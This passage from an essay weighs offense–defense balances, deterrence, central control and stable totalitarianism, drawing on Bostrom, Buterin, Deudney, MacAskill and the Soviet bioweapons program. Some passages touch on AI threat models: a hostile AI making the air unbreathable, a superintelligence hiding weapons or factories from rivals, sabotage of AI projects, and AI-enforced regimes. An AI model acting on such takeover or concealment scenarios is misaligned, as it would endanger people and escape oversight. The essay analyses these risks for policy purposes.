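| 90% | 9 | 50 | 79 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 85 |

The 14 percent is an early figure that will probably rise, but the table shows why finding flaws and fixing them are separate problems. A more elaborate model, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), lets the number of attackers pursuing each flaw grow until the flaw is patched. In this model, the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes that defenders repair every flaw they learn of and that later updates don't undo the repair.

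The search for flaws also seems far from complete. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a team at Arizona State University that used older AI models to find about 300 flaws in the Linux operating system. Better workflows raised the total to about 600, and training on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000, too many for the team to keep up with reporting. If a change of method can more than triple the count, most of the flaws were still undiscovered at the start. In the simple model, better tools help attackers at that stage.

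*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by mid-November the number of publicly disclosed flaws for the year had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. It also mentions outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, which suggest that hurried patches were breaking things. But Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked.

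These totals count the flaws defenders know about, not the ones attackers can use. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers were known to have exploited only about 1 percent of the flaws AI had discovered. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out attacks nobody has noticed.

So far, the evidence supports Mozilla's optimism for well-funded teams, but not yet for software in general. Whether defenders catch up depends largely on how many people can write and test patches, which money and policy can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists model access, research funding and deployment standards among the choices that affect the balance. It adds that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools partly because they have no standard way to check the tools' quality, a problem attackers do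 not have.

Anthropic made one such choice when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners before any general release. This was differential development through access, and it gave defenders a head start. It also let one company decide who counted as a defender, which does not fit easily with Buterin's preference for tools that nobody controls.

### When defensive technology makes others less safe

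An essay on the blog The Course Correct criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technology. Drawing on international relations, it argues that no technology inherently favors offense or defense, because its effect depends on who has it, what those actors want and how others respond. The essay therefore favors putting more effort into alliances and political institutions.

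Missile shields are the standard example, and a simple calculation shows why Jervis thought they could encourage attack. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads still arrive. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the other side's warheads, the shield can stop all 100 that remain. Bostrom gives a related example from the Cold War. Hardened missile silos can ensure that a country can retaliate, but enough missiles to guarantee retaliation might also be enough to destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike.

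A small improvement in defense may also leave the incentive to attack in place. In the essay's invented example, country A must spend three dollars on an attack for every dollar B spends on defense, but six dollars on defense for every dollar B spends on attack. Both countries then have more reason to attack than to defend. Cutting A's defense cost from six dollars to four would not change this, but cutting it to one would. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a compatible result with a different argument. If states do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, a partial shift away from strong offense could leave them worse off.

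Defense against one country can even encourage another to attack. In the same example, A builds walls to keep B out. A third country, C, has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it for fear of infecting its own people. By reducing that danger, the walls make an attack on A more attractive. The case is contrived, but vaccines raise a similar concern. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own population could release a disease more safely than one whose vaccine was available to everyone. This is a reason to share defenses widely, as Buterin wants to do.

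The criticism applies most strongly to rival states, since either might attack. It applies less to a lone terrorist with a pathogen, because everyone else is clearly defending. The author accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising. Air filters in a school don't threaten anyone, and the same is mostly true of software patches, although a government that has secured its own networks may feel freer to attack another country's.

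International relations scholars also disagree about what a defensive advantage could achieve. Defensive realists hope that states can show peaceful intentions by choosing weapons suited only to defense. Offensive realists reply that aggressors have strong reasons to hide their intentions and can later use the same technology to attack. On an intermediate view, technology and geography affect whether aggression can succeed, and therefore whether competition turns into war, even if states always compete and never trust one another. Wide stretches of water make invasion harder, for example, while fast armored offensives and better ways of destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons make attack more tempting. A defensive advantage would then strengthen deterrence and might reduce fighting, but the security dilemma would persist and states would remain suspicious and armed.

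Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argues that the historical record on military technology suggests the reverse of the conventional view that strong offense makes war more likely. One possible reason is that strong offense makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, so cautious leaders may avoid starting one. If so, people could shift the balance toward defense without making war less likely.

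### Does the balance rarely change?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who favors faster progress as a response to Bostrom's black balls, argues that the balance rarely changes much. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, despite gunpowder, industry and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and sequencing a human genome about a million times cheaper, but the damage from cyberattacks and biological attacks has not risen to match. Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers must also defend themselves. Hackers, for example, need secure computers, and invaders have to hold what they conquer.

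Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) adds an economic explanation. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any effective countermeasure that cost less than losing the carrier. The more a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims have reason to spend on countering it. This explains how outcomes could stay stable while technology changes, but only if a countermeasure exists and defenders have time to build it. It also implies that past stability depended partly on defensive effort, so that stability is not a reason to stop the effort.

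O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that war deaths do not measure the balance. Strong defenses can prolong a war and increase deaths, as in the First World War. Territory may be a better indicator. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have held in prehistory. That suggests a long trend toward larger political units, although conquest is only one possible cause.

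O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, though the average shows no trend. If the main concern is a war that kills nearly everyone, the worst cases matter more than the typical one. A commenter offered a different explanation, that wars were once fought separately in different regions, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. For example, the English Civil War killed a large share of England's population but hardly affected the world total.

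O'Keefe's most important objection is that a brief advantage can be enough. If one people wipes out another, it doesn't help the victims that defense recovers a century later. O'Keefe was writing about whether a hostile AI could defeat humanity, and he doubts that Tabarrok's stabilizing mechanism would apply there, because an AI that made the air unbreathable would not need to defend itself against its own weapon.

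### Temporary and lasting shifts

Offense can therefore win decisively for short periods even if the average balance is stable over six centuries. Differential development is best suited to such periods, because it can shorten the time between a weapon and its countermeasure. Where no adequate protection is possible, it only delays the danger, as Bostrom accepts.

At technological maturity, the order of invention would no longer matter, but people would still decide how much defense to build and who should have it. In the software model, thorough searching and patching could keep programs secure permanently, though neglect could make them vulnerable again. In the missile model, a defender who matched the attacker's spending would fail to protect a city, however much both spent. Policy could therefore still change the balance in some domains, while in others the limits of what anyone can build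 would settle it. Buterin's air filters and lamps would help during a dangerous transition even if, at maturity, someone could make a pathogen that defeats every such defense.

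## If offense dominates, is central control the only answer?

The offense conditional is the claim that if attack is easier than defense in some domain, and nothing anyone can build will change that, then security there needs central control. The claim is false if independent actors can keep the peace without being able to block attacks. Even if it is true, it gives little reason to centralize when the central authority would create as much danger as it removes.

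### Deterrence without defense

An attack can be easy and still not be worth carrying out. Let G be the attacker's gain, L the penalty, and c the chance that others identify the attacker and impose the penalty. Someone who weighs only costs and benefits will hold back if

c × L > G

Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.2. The expected penalty is 20, twice the gain, so the attack is not worthwhile even though the attacker would escape punishment four times out of five. It becomes worthwhile only when the chance of detection falls below 0.1.

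This calculation assumes that every attack succeeds, the most offense-dominant case possible. Defenses would lower an attacker's expected gain, but deterrence can work without them.

In 2026 Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to verify how AI hardware is used, applied this reasoning to a world of many independent powers. Security experts often speak of a "defender's dilemma", in which the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. Cankaya argues that independent powers can maintain the opposite, an "attacker's dilemma", in which the attacker must stay hidden through every stage of the plan because the others need to notice only once.

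For example, if a plan has ten steps and each carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, others will discover it about 40 percent of the time. If it also needs 50 accomplices, each with a 1 percent chance of talking, the accomplices alone create a 39 percent chance of exposure. Larger attacks usually need more steps and more people, so the chance of detection tends to rise with the damage planned. Defenders can also conceal how much they can detect, to keep attackers uncertain of their risk.

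One reply is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would undermine deterrence, which assumes that the victims survive, can punish the attacker, and can watch the places where an attack might be prepared. A superintelligent AI might invent a weapon nobody was looking for, or build factories underground or in space where rivals could not reach them. It would also need no human accomplices, who might reveal the plan. This is a serious problem if one AI is far ahead of the rest, but less so if several comparable AIs are watching one another. Rivals might also agree that nobody should build superintelligence, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

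### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence does not work on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. If an attacker values the destruction at 1,000 and regards the worst possible penalty as a loss of 100, even certain punishment will not deter them.

Deterrence also fails when nobody can tell who attacked. Mistaken accusations make this worse, because an actor that expects punishment either way has less reason to hold back. If f is the chance of being punished for an attack one did not commit, the condition becomes

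(c − f) × L > G

With c at 0.2 and f at 0.12, attacking raises the expected penalty by only 8, which is less than the gain of 10. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. Investigators publicly pursued one scientist, who later received a settlement from the government. In 2008 they accused another, who worked at an Army biodefense laboratory and died before any trial. If one country can take seven years to reach a disputed answer about letters mailed on its own territory, rival states might never agree on who released a virus.

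A first strike that disarms the victim creates a different problem, because the victim may know exactly who attacked and be unable to respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much victory must be worth before a nuclear first strike pays:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, I is the loss from striking, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails to disarm the rival. The table uses invented values of 1 for I and 1,000 for D.

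| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | How much victory must be worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,010 |
| 50% | 1,002 |
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 11 |

The formula leaves out the risk of waiting. Suppose a state sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will strike first and do 1,000 in damage. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 100. If the state's own strike would succeed 90 percent of the time, the gain needed to justify attacking drops from 112 to about 1, and the rival can make the same calculation.

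Missile submarines are the standard protection against this, but they may have been less safe than most people believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that, for a period in the Cold War, the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew where they were. Bostrom also cites an estimate that the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 percent, though Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low.

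Even strong deterrence may not last. If its risk of failure is a constant 0.5 percent a year, it has a 61 percent chance of lasting one century and an 8 percent chance of lasting five centuries.

### Deterrence between AI powers

Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review these fears and the doubts of political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead.

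*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that deterrence fails in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. If the leader succeeds and controls its AI, it dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot strike back. If the leader fails to control it, both sides suffer the disaster. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that domination would be complete, because a leader that could not find its rival's submarines would still risk retaliation.

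In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't require a second strike. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centers. Because the sabotage comes before any state has won, rivals don't need to be able to retaliate afterward. But they must notice the project in time and be willing to act.

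Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the 2026 review, consider this kind of deterrence promising compared with racing, since both sides would slow down (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). They doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently. They also warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

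The threat of attack may also be believable only in an emergency, when there is little time left to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

### Mutual restraint without a ruler

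The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that states can be restrained without putting a ruler above them. According to a Carnegie Council review of his book *Bounding Power*, he defines anarchy as the absence of authoritative order and hierarchy as order through subordination. He adds a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which order comes from mutual restraints.

Deudney still wants states to be restrained. His publisher, Princeton University Press, summarizes the book as claiming that security now requires a "mutually restraining world government" and that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union. In a negarchy, the members can restrain one another and whatever common institutions they create, whereas in a hierarchy the center can stop its members but they cannot stop the center.

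A design in *d/acc* works in a similar way, although Buterin does not use Deudney's term. Industrial AI chips would keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Each set of signatures would apply to every chip, so any one body could halt all the chips, but none could shut down a rival's while keeping its friends' running. The design would be much less suitable for tasks that require the three bodies to agree on quick action.

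Deudney's historical example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861 (*The Philadelphian system*, online 2009). He argues that the Union's theory of security was better than the usual "realist" theory in international relations because it dealt with despotism at home as well as war between states. The states gave up the right to make treaties, and they could not keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. They kept their militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860.

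This arrangement lasted for more than seventy years, helped by two oceans and mostly weak neighbors. The limits on federal power also protected slavery in the states that practiced it. Mutual restraint worked as long as the members were willing to stay. When eleven states left, the Union had to let them go or force them back, and the war that followed killed roughly 700,000 people.

A global version would also be hard to establish. Bostrom notes that the Cold War powers all recognized the nuclear danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by eliminating most of their weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Technology might make agreement easier in future. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control treaties and might allow states to make binding commitments.

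### Does a central authority remove the danger?

Bostrom himself lists drawbacks of central control. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and intolerant majorities impose their views. People who knew they were always on record might become cautious and conventional. A world government would reduce useful competition between states, and because it would be further from the people it governed, it might seem less legitimate and drift from the public interest. He also calls it a possible "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might permanently prevent the political experiments that would reveal a better alternative.

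**Surveillance on standby.** A dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. This risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A careful government might switch on home cameras only with a warrant, but a later government would inherit the same cameras. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use and showing officials only the information they need.

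Requiring more approvals makes misuse less likely but makes failure in an emergency more likely. Suppose five parties each have a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, all independently. If all five must approve, the chance that corrupt parties can misuse the system is one in 100,000, but the chance that it fails in an emergency is 23 percent. If any three are enough, the chance of misuse is about 0.9 percent and the chance of failure is about 0.1 percent. The assumption of independence is weak, because anyone who seized the government could replace several of the five at once.

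Bostrom has two further replies. A well-intentioned surveillance system begun in calm times might prevent someone from building a worse one in a panic. And even if the system did increase the risk of totalitarianism, protection from mass destruction might be worth it. The first reply is convincing only if a crisis would probably lead to mass surveillance anyway. The second depends on how long a captured regime would last, since a permanent tyranny could be worse than a disaster from which people recover. Yearly risks compound here as they do in the argument against deterrence, so an authority with a 0.5 percent yearly risk of capture has only an 8 percent chance of avoiding it for five centuries.

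**Danger from the center.** Buterin's examples of harm by central institutions come mostly from the Covid pandemic, but *d/acc* also names militaries as the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He argues that militaries have been willing to take frightening risks and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

A supporter of central control can reply that militaries take many of these risks because they have rivals. A world authority would have fewer reasons to develop dangerous weapons in secret, and could inspect the laboratories that governments now hide from one another. This is a good answer to the argument about arms races, but it is less convincing about accidents or a world authority that fears rebellion. Bostrom himself mentions that such an authority might keep nuclear weapons in case anyone tried to rebuild their own after a ban. People would still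 control those weapons, and civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states.

Ćirković fears that surveillance could radicalize people, so he recommends working to deradicalize them. He suspects this may be easier with those whose original grievance was against totalitarianism.

But effective surveillance can catch far more attackers than it creates. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers and the police stop half of them, so 4,000 get through. If better surveillance stopped 99 percent, only 80 would get through, and attackers would have to become fifty times as numerous to cancel the improvement. But if surveillance only raised the share stopped from 50 to 60 percent, a 25 percent increase in attackers would cancel it. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against partial surveillance, which may anger people well before it can protect them. He concedes that if humanity is unlucky,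 something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could still be necessary.

Restricting powerful AI to a few organizations may create single points of failure, even without a world government. If everyone relies on the same system, one flaw or one corrupt operator can affect them all. But giving more organizations a dangerous capability also creates more chances for misuse.

Which effect is larger depends on how failures combine. Suppose each organization has an independent 5 percent chance of failing badly. If any single failure would be a catastrophe, the risk is 5 percent with one organization and about 40 percent with ten. If society is safe as long as at least one organization keeps working, the risk with ten is almost zero. A leaked pathogen is close to the first case. Mistaken advice about a disease is closer to the second, because people can compare advisers and abandon those who are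 wrong.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States should not try to beat China at centralization, which an authoritarian system will always do better. It considers pluralism a strength that China cannot copy without losing control, and defends it mainly on grounds of political freedom and competition with China. But it makes an exception for capabilities whose misuse could endanger everyone, accepting that nobody should give an unverified stranger AI capabilities that would substantially help in making a pathogen.

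### When common enforcement is needed

Deterrence has a reasonable chance of working when others can identify the attackers, the attackers have something to lose, and someone would survive to retaliate. Many wars of conquest meet these conditions, even when invading takes few resources. Deterrence can also be good enough against minor sabotage, because society can survive the attacks that aren't deterred.

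Independent action works much less well when one successful attack would be disastrous for everyone and punishment would come too late or never reach the attacker. An easily made pathogen is the clearest example. States need common rules and inspections to deal with the threat of a disarming first strike mainly when they cannot protect their weapons. A race to superintelligence raises the same problem only if a lead would be decisive, or if losing control of one system would endanger everyone.

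Many governments could share enforcement and inspect one another. But if one unpoliced country could cause a catastrophe, no government can be free to leave, and the others must be able to compel any that refuses to take part. Deudney's union would then need much of the power of Bostrom's singleton. The main remaining difference would be whether its members could still restrain the institution that used this power.

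## If defense dominates, are people free and safe?

Under the defense conditional, many independent actors can be secure if defense dominates. But an "independent actor" may be a country, and a country can be safe from its neighbors while its people are in danger from their own government. So two balances matter. The external balance is how hard it is for outsiders to conquer a community compared with how hard it is to keep them out. The internal balance is how hard it is for a ruler to control the community's people compared with how hard it is for them to resist or remove the ruler.

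A country can have any combination of the two:

| | People can resist or remove their rulers | Rulers firmly control the people |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to invade | Switzerland today | North Korea today |
| Easy to invade | Denmark in 1940 | Cambodia in 1978 |

Making every community safe from invasion could also protect governments that kill their own people. Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), notes that the Khmer Rouge had the highest per capita death rate of any totalitarian regime, with a quarter of Cambodians dead after three years. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks. Vietnam was a one-party state with its own reasons for invading, but the invasion ended the mass killing. If Cambodia had been as hard to invade as North Korea, the Khmer Rouge might have stayed in power for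 much longer.

In *d/acc*, Buterin recognizes the problem when he rejects feudal castles as a model of defense. Mountains protect whoever lives among them, whereas a castle protected a lord from his own peasants as well as from rival lords. Similarly, any household today can run an air filter, but a government that owns a missile shield decides whom it covers. The shield also protects that government from foreigners who might want to overthrow it.

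### How a tyranny could become permanent

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by an organization that gives career advice, totalitarian states have typically fallen to war, resistance or failed plans for succession. The argument that a well-defended tyranny could last forever has to rule out all three:

1. Strong defenses stop other countries from removing the ruler by force.
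2. Automated police, soldiers and workers free the ruler from depending on people who might refuse to cooperate.
3. The ruler never dies, or can ensure that every successor has the same aims.
4. Little else disrupts the regime, because technology is mature and its leaders can predict and manage most natural disasters.
5. The regime therefore lasts indefinitely.

Step 1 matters because isolation has been dangerous for totalitarian regimes. Caplan argues that their rulers face a dilemma. If officials see that people in freer countries are richer and happier, they lose faith in their own system. If the regime cuts off contact, it learns and grows more slowly, and may eventually become so weak that foreigners can remove it at little risk.

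A defensive advantage makes isolation safer. Suppose a regime stops growing while a rival of the same size grows by 2 percent a year, and both spend the same share of income on their forces. In the simple formula p = A/(A + dD), A and D are the attacker's and defender's forces, and d is the defender's advantage. The rival reaches a 90 percent chance of conquering the regime after about 111 years if d is 1, 222 years if d is 9, and 343 years if d is 99. If the rival keeps growing, even a huge fixed advantage only delays the regime's removal. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because a stagnant country would also miss out on new weapons. But at technological maturity, the rival would run out of new inventions too. If its economy also stopped growing, the isolated regime would fall no further behind.

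Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that dictators' dependence on other people is an important check on their power. He credits people in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. In November 1989, East German border guards facing a large crowd opened the gates. Robot guards might have followed their standing orders instead. A ruler who needs workers and taxpayers also has some reason to keep people alive and productive, and automation could remove that reason too.

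Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the real danger to such regimes was secret skeptics inside the ruling party, so step 3 matters most. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died. Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward markets, and the Soviet Union collapsed after Gorbachev's reforms. Caplan argues that these systems were most secure when conditions were worst, and that they softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

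Technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan mentions brain scans that expose skeptics, genetic screening for obedience, psychiatric drugs that make people more docile, and life extension that keeps a leader in power indefinitely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the leadership, police and army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But the copies might not get along, since each would want to be in charge, as Stalin did.

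Another design avoids that difficulty. MacAskill, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a government that trains an AI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the police and army. The government stores copies in several places so that no single accident can destroy the system. The AI's values might drift as it learns, so its operators periodically reload the original version and use it to check the current one. One country could do this without ruling the world. But it would have to give an AI exactly the goals it wanted, and present methods are too unreliable for that.

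A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the possibility that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year. If that risk never changes, the regime has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting five centuries. If the regime instead halves the yearly risk every ten years, it has about a 67 percent chance of never falling, because the later risks shrink so fast that their total stays small. The same arithmetic would apply to a free society that kept reducing its risk of tyranny.

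In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of his argument, MacAskill writes that indefinite defense dominance could enable "a permanently stable concentration of power". He accepts that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. His main example of a lasting one is space settlement. If star systems are very hard to conquer, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely, along with whatever governments they bring.

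The argument is plausible as a warning, but it depends on several developments happening together. Strong defenses are only step 1. A regime that had them but still relied on human officials would face the same succession problem that weakened the Soviet Union, even though nobody invaded that country after 1945.

### Hidden weapons programs

A well-defended community may also be dangerous to outsiders. Fortifications, distance and secrecy keep out inspectors as well as invaders, so a community that nobody can conquer could quietly prepare an attack in a domain where offense has the advantage. The Soviet Union did something close to this with biological weapons.

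The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons program in November 1969 and then destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. In his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators deleted on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

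At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its program. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. Its bombers could have reached Europe and China with these weapons, but not the continental United States.

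Much of this work took place under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek's memoir of his time as a senior official there, describes it as the hub of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), even its managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or talked about their work later. An earlier sign came in 1979, when anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

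In October 1989, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, the director of a major facility defected to Britain and described the program. Many people have the chance to expose a large secret project, as Cankaya's "attacker's dilemma" suggests, but in a closed country exposure can take decades.

Exposure did not end the program either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992 and promised to abolish it. Russia agreed that September to open its military facilities to visits, but the talks on how to do so failed between 1993 and 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

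The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a weapons program does not exist. Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its program. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed facilities, but this could not prove that there were none. Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Still, a government that wanted to comply with the treaty would have had no good way to verify that its rival was complying.

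Nuclear weapons made it too dangerous to force inspectors into the Soviet Union. Iraq had no such protection, and after losing the Gulf War in 1991 it had to let in United Nations inspectors. It hid its biological weapons program from them until 1995, when it admitted the program existed. In 1996 the inspectors oversaw the demolition of its main production plant. Forced inspection can therefore work against a weak country, but countries can also use force because of a mistaken suspicion. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

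### Why strong defenses make agreements harder to enforce

Deterrence works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking a rule. Strong defenses can lower both the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty, because outsiders see less of what happens behind them and can do less about it.

In the earlier example, an offense brought a gain of 10 and a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 100. If the offense is secretly building a banned weapon, a government would then face an expected penalty of 20. The expected penalty falls to 12 if secrecy cuts the chance of the penalty to 0.12, or if stronger defenses instead cut the penalty to 60. Either change alone leaves the government with a reason to comply, because 12 is still more than the gain. Together they reduce the expected penalty to 7.2, which is less than the gain, so the government is better off cheating.

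Other members of the agreement may then hide and fortify their own laboratories in case someone else is cheating. Their compliance also becomes harder to check, so suspicion grows even if every member is peaceful. Jervis thought a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons would nearly abolish the security dilemma. But even though a fortress is clearly defensive, neighbors still have reason to worry if they cannot see what its owner is making inside.

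This problem is much worse for some defenses than others. Underground sites, closed borders and encrypted networks can hide a weapons program, while air filters and software patches hide very little.

### Can exit, trade and inspection solve these problems?

Defenders of pluralism can reply that people can leave a bad community. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Caplan adds that competition for residents and capital pushes governments to treat their citizens well, and that people can compare policies more easily when different countries try different ones.

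These benefits depend on rulers letting people out and other communities letting them in. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. Its government then built the Berlin Wall, which it called an "anti-fascist protection rampart", and told its guards to stop people from escaping. Outsiders could not easily enforce a right to leave against a ruler with impregnable defenses. Departures might also put less pressure on a ruler with robot workers, who would lose little when people left. But that ruler might also have less reason to stop them, so leaving could still save individuals even if it did not improve the government.

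Pluralists can try to protect individuals from the state as well as states from one another. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends communication tools that work despite AI surveillance and censorship. For democracies, it suggests buying military AI from several suppliers and requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. These safeguards have to be in place before anyone seizes power, since a dictator would be unlikely to adopt them.

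Buterin puts much of his hope in cryptography. *My techno-optimism* mentions a prediction by the economist David Friedman that governments will watch more and more of physical life while encryption keeps online life private. Buterin admits this is far from guaranteed. Encryption protects a message in transit, but does not help if a camera can see the screen. To keep their online lives private, people would also need private rooms and devices that the government did not control, and these would also be useful to someone designing a pathogen.

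Who controls a technology can matter more than what it does. Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3 percent if parents were free to choose how to use it, but raise it to 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively. He presents these numbers as guesses meant to clarify his reasoning.

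Trade gives outsiders some influence over a regime they cannot invade. They can refuse to sell it essential goods, and trade also exposes officials to the comparisons that Caplan thinks undermine their faith. Buterin favors easy trade, but he also wants technology that lets people live comfortably without long international supply chains, and a government could use it to withstand sanctions. Sanctions work only if the regime needs something it cannot make, such as advanced computer chips, whose supply chain is currently spread over a few countries. At technological maturity, a large community might be able to make everything itself.

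The remaining reply is inspection by consent. After the Soviet collapse, American and European aid paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, and foreigners gained access to them. Leitenberg says this access gave assurance that the work there had become legitimate. But aid did not get foreigners into the three military laboratories, which suggests that payment works best for facilities a government is already willing to give up. Russia would have needed a stronger reason to open the military laboratories, such as equally thorough access to laboratories in the West.

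In future, countries might use AI to make such agreements binding. MacAskill proposes that two countries could each check that all of the other's military and police AIs will uphold a treaty. People would need to be able to work out an AI's goals from its internal workings, and each country would have to be confident that the other had no undeclared machines. Governments may be more willing to accept intrusive rules if those rules expire unless renewed. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, an international satellite project whose first agreements were interim, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But a member that had become impregnable in the meantime could easily leave when the rules expired.

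### Many tyrannies or one

Even if some tyrannies become permanent, pluralism might be better than a world government that could become a tyranny itself. Suppose a world government has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and so does each of ten independent countries with equal populations. Either way, 20 percent of people end up under tyranny on average. With ten countries, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one becomes a tyranny, but only about a one in ten million chance that all do.

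Someone who cares only about the expected number of victims would be indifferent between ten countries and a world government. The case for ten countries is that the free ones can take in refugees and preserve alternatives. But a world government, if it stayed free, could stop atrocities anywhere, whereas ten impregnable countries could not rescue one another's people.

The comparison changes over time if countries can move in both directions. Let f be the yearly chance that a free country becomes a tyranny, and e the yearly chance that a tyranny becomes free. In the long run, the expected share of countries under tyranny approaches

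f / (f + e)

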